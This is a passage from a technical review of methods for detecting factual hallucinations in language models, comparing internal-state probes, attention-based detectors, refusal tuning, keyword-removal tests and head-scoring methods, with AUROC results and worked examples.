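$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the block. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and reaches $\log 2\approx0.69$ if $P$ and $Q$ share no tokens. An error was classed as an associated hallucination if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The paper's example of an unassociated hallucination is giving Tokyo as Obama's birthplace.

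The label therefore contains information about attention to the subject. Blocking attention might change little because there was little to block, which gives an attention-based detector an advantage on unassociated errors. The rule also removes errors with weak attention from the associated group, so a detector that looks for weak attention will probably fail there. The gap between 0.92 and 0.58 comes partly from how the errors were sorted.

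### What right answers and associated errors have in common

Three interventions changed the output most when the answer was correct: corrupting the subject's representation in the early MLPs, blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle layers, and corrupting the last position in the later layers. The same three had large effects on associated errors and smaller effects on unassociated errors. The attention result follows largely from how the errors were labeled, and the other two results follow from it less directly.

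Cheang and colleagues also measured the length of the vectors at the subject's tokens. For associated errors in LLaMA, it was about 99% of the length for right answers. For unassociated errors, it was about 96% at the first layer and lower in the middle layers. The first-layer gap appears before the model has done much enrichment, so it probably reflects how familiar the name's tokens are.

To explain the difference, they looked at how well the input $x$ to an MLP's final weight matrix lines up with the directions that the matrix amplifies most. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the overlap is

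$$r(x)=\frac{\lVert x^{\top}VV^{\top}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

If an input has length 5 and its component along these directions has length 4, the overlap is 4²/5², or 0.64. Inputs with a low overlap produce short outputs. In both models, the overlap was clearly lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues infer that the models learned enough during training about the subjects of associated errors, but not about the subjects of unassociated ones.

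The attention heads carried about as much from the subject to the last position in associated errors as in right answers, measured by the length of the vectors they added. In both cases, the vectors at the last position then became specific to the person. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between these vectors for different questions had dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.2. For unassociated errors it dropped only to about 0.5, as expected if the model were giving a generic answer to "the name of the father of".

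They conclude that the model's internal states reflect whether it is drawing on what it has learned about a subject, not whether the answer is true. Part of their evidence that the states don't reflect truth is the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well two groups form separate clusters. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the groups overlap. In LLaMA, the coefficient was 0.397 for unassociated errors against right answers and 0.002 for associated errors against right answers.

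That measure could miss a difference that a detector could use. When vectors within each group point in many directions, as these do, the groups won't form clusters even if one direction separates them fairly well. A probe trained on the same position did detect some difference.

### How the detectors did

For each test, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random samples. Three of the detectors use the model's internal states. One of these, which follows SAT Probe, uses the attention weights from the last position to the subject's tokens across all layers.

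| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention weights to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

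A second table in the paper gives different Mistral figures for two of these detectors. The subject's vector scores 0.59 and 0.89, and page views score 0.57 and 0.81. The pattern is the same with either set of figures.

Page views alone scored 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, close to the 0.92 for attention, so a detector could do well on these errors mainly by recognising obscure names. Page views scored about 0.5 on associated errors, so those subjects were about as popular as the ones the model got right, and recognising obscure names would not help a detector.

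The models' own confidence did not help either. Its AUROC was 0.49 or 0.46, so the models were at least as sure of their associated errors as of their right answers. Sampling five answers per question and scoring how well they agreed helped a little on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 in both models, compared with 0.84 on unassociated errors.

The best detector scores 0.69, which is above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The paper's title therefore overstates the result, because LLaMA's last-position vector contains some information about whether an associated answer is right. The attention detector is less convincing because its interval for Mistral, 0.50 to 0.67, includes chance.

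A score of 0.69 would be hard to use in practice. At its middle threshold, the last-position detector caught 60.1% of associated errors and passed 67.9% of right answers. Of every 100 questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA answered 52 correctly and made 14 associated errors. If the detector's rates held for these questions, it would flag about 8 of the 14 associated errors and 17 of the 52 right answers. The version trained on unassociated errors would flag about 29 of the 34 unassociated errors and only 4 right answers.

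### Teaching a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. Afterwards it declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind but only 28% of the associated kind. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it refused associated errors about as often as it refused questions it could answer.

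After training on associated errors, the model declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues think this is because the vectors for associated errors are too varied to share a learnable pattern. Unassociated errors do share one, but that pattern may partly reflect unfamiliar names. Learning to decline questions about unfamiliar people would not teach a model to decline one about Obama.

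### Did the model have the right answer?

An associated hallucination isn't necessarily an extraction failure, because Cheang and colleagues don't check whether the subject's vector also held the right attribute.

Their choice of relations makes it quite possible that it didn't. Three of the four are about a family member's name, and the tests of linear maps in OLMo-3-7B found that a person's father is seldom prominent in the person's vector. A model could know a lot about a politician without having his father's name available there. The relations also leave less room for confusion than a city does, since a person may have lived in several cities but has one father. The paper doesn't classify the wrong answers by whether they were other facts about the same person.

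The results therefore apply to errors that depend on the subject, whichever step failed. Extraction failures about famous people should mostly be errors of this kind, so the detectors would probably miss them too, but this is an inference.

### Attention to the name and attention to the question

Another reason to expect SAT Probe to miss extraction failures is that, for questions like the one about Obama, it uses only the attention to the name. Weak attention there may mostly mean that the model doesn't know much about the subject.

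If the heads copy Chicago from Obama's vector, they have attended to his name, but the words that ask for a birthplace may have had too little influence. If so, a detector for extraction failures should measure the influence of the words that express the relation, either alone or relative to the name's. This is an inference from how the probe works and from the additive account of recall. Neither Yuksekgonul and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues tested a detector that uses attention to the relation's words.

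Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that they could have expected the opposite result, that more attention to the constraint would go with more hallucination. This might be true of a model that relies too much on a famous name. But the attention detector in the later study was a trained probe, which could have learned to treat strong attention as a warning, and it still scored only 0.58. Either the attention weights on the name carry little information about these errors, or 2,000 training examples were too few for the probe to find it.

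Weak attention to "born" wouldn't reliably indicate an error either. In the invented example where Chicago scores higher than Honolulu, the relation heads work normally and raise Chicago's score more because Chicago is a more common birthplace. In Pythia models, the relation's tokens can already hold information about the subject, so a head that attends to "born" may be copying something about Obama.

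### Removing words from the question

Another way to find out which words an answer depends on is to remove words and see whether the answer changes. Two 2026 papers by overlapping teams use questions designed so that a strong association competes with the right answer.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question has a description that fits both scientists and one fact that rules out one of them. In their example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the deciding fact is that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model that links relativity with Einstein strongly enough may answer Einstein anyway. The researchers tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web access. Error rates ranged from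 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to give only a name. Many of the errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

This shows that newer and larger models also make errors about facts they know. But the test measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether any particular head is responsible. The task also reverses the Obama question, since the prompt supplies the attributes and the model has to choose the person.

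Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used these questions to build a detector. They score the model's chosen answer $y_c$ and the alternative $y_a$ by their log-likelihood per token, $\ell$, and take the difference:

$$m(x)=\ell(y_c\mid x)-\ell(y_a\mid x)$$

Then they replace the input vectors of one keyword $k$ with an average vector and measure how much the difference shrinks, $u_k=m(x)-m(x\setminus k)$. As an invented example, suppose the difference is 0.4 in favor of Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, and 0.3 in favor of Stewart when the phrase "Warner Bros. Records" is replaced. The effect of the phrase is then $0.4-(-0.3)=0.7$.

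The size of the effect doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the scientist questions, single keywords changed the margin by 0.45 on average in 454 wrong responses and by 0.50 in 612 right ones. Tong and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they remove an influential keyword and retest the others. If the answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword should make the model switch to the right answer and depend strongly on the decisive fact. If the answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it should leave the model unsure. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguishes the two patterns.

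The table compares this detector with others for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both on all the scientist questions and on the subset where separate tests showed that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Type of detector | AUROC, facts known | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing keywords, two stages | 0.910 | 0.794 |
| Internal vectors (three methods) | 0.573–0.730 | 0.569–0.657 |
| Uncertainty (three methods) | 0.518–0.593 | 0.528–0.580 |

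On known facts, internal vectors and uncertainty scored close to what Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors, on a different task and a slightly newer model. Removing keywords did much better. It also transferred well, scoring 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings after training only on the scientist questions.

Some results don't fit Tong and colleagues' explanation. They sorted errors by apparent cause and found that a misleading association in the prompt accounted for 57% of errors on the scientist questions with known facts but only 11% on TriviaQA. Their explanation predicts weaker detection on TriviaQA, yet the detector scored 0.949 there. The method may be detecting something more general, such as how much better the chosen answer fits the question than the alternative does.

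The detector also needs an alternative answer to compare with. The prompt supplies one in the scientist questions, and a language model generates one for two open-ended data sets. Someone checking "Chicago" would need a candidate such as Honolulu, and if the alternative were also wrong, removing the misleading word might not reveal anything. The detector has to run the model many times per question. Tong and colleagues reduced the computation by using attention to choose which words to remove, and the score on known facts fell only from 0.910 to 0.906. Attention helps to find the influential words in that version, but the effect of removing them still determines whether the answer is suspect.

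### Scoring heads by what they write

A detector could instead use the content of each head's output, which would distinguish a head that writes Chicago from one that writes Honolulu.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored heads in this way to find those that answer a question from a sentence hidden in a long text, where the answer doesn't appear word for word. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much each head adds to the correct token's logit from each position, the same quantity that the study of Pythia-2.8b used to sort heads. It sums these contributions over the hidden sentence, subtracts the amount expected from an equally long stretch of the remaining text, and averages the result over many questions.

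In the LOCOS illustration, the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is a person called Yuki. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another head puts only 0.08 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds 1.3 to that logit. A score based on attention would select the first head, while LOCOS selects the second.

To check LOCOS's choice of heads, they disabled the 50 it scored highest in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. A measure of word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.401 to zero, compared with 0.292 when they disabled the heads chosen by the best attention-based method. They also built a version of LOCOS that differed only in using attention weights instead of what heads write. Disabling the heads it chose in Qwen3-8B reduced overlap to 0.148, so looking at what heads write helped. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention version did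 better. Disabling 20 heads reduced overlap to 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. What heads write is a better guide than attention in most of their models, but not all.

A model recalls a birthplace using different heads from the ones LOCOS finds. When Gema and colleagues disabled the LOCOS heads, accuracy on stored facts, such as which country a city is in, stayed close to normal. Applying the method to recall would mean treating the subject's name as the hidden sentence and scoring the heads again.

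More basically, LOCOS needs the correct token, which someone checking an answer doesn't have. *HalluSAE* (2026) has the same limitation, because it scores each sparse autoencoder feature by how much more it adds to the wrong answer's logit than to the right answer's. A feature can have a positive score while raising both logits, for example by adding 3 to Chicago (wrong) and 1.5 to Honolulu (right), although the paper says that a feature with a positive score raises the wrong answer and suppresses the right one.

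*TriLens* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need the right answer. The method applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the running vector in every layer, and calculates the entropy of each result, which is low when the output clearly favours a few tokens. The detector learns from how these entropies change through the layers. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is ahead, so it is the same whether attention output gives Chicago 71% and Honolulu 26% or the reverse. The detector could pick up that two cities both have substantial probability, or that the layers settle in an unusual order, but the entropies from a single layer can't show that the wrong city is ahead.

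A detector could combine these ideas by using the model's own top two answers in place of the correct token. It would measure how much of the top answer's lead over the second comes from heads reading the subject's name, and how much from heads reading the relation's words. If Chicago leads Honolulu only because of what the heads copy from "Obama", while reading "was born in" raises Honolulu relative to Chicago, the answer is suspect. None of these papers tests such a measure.

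Such a detector would also raise false alarms. In the Pythia study, head L22H15 puts "basketball" ahead of "games" only because it reads Michael Jordan's name, and "basketball" is the correct answer. A usable detector would have to learn how much of an answer's lead normally comes from the name for each kind of question, which again requires answers already marked right or wrong.
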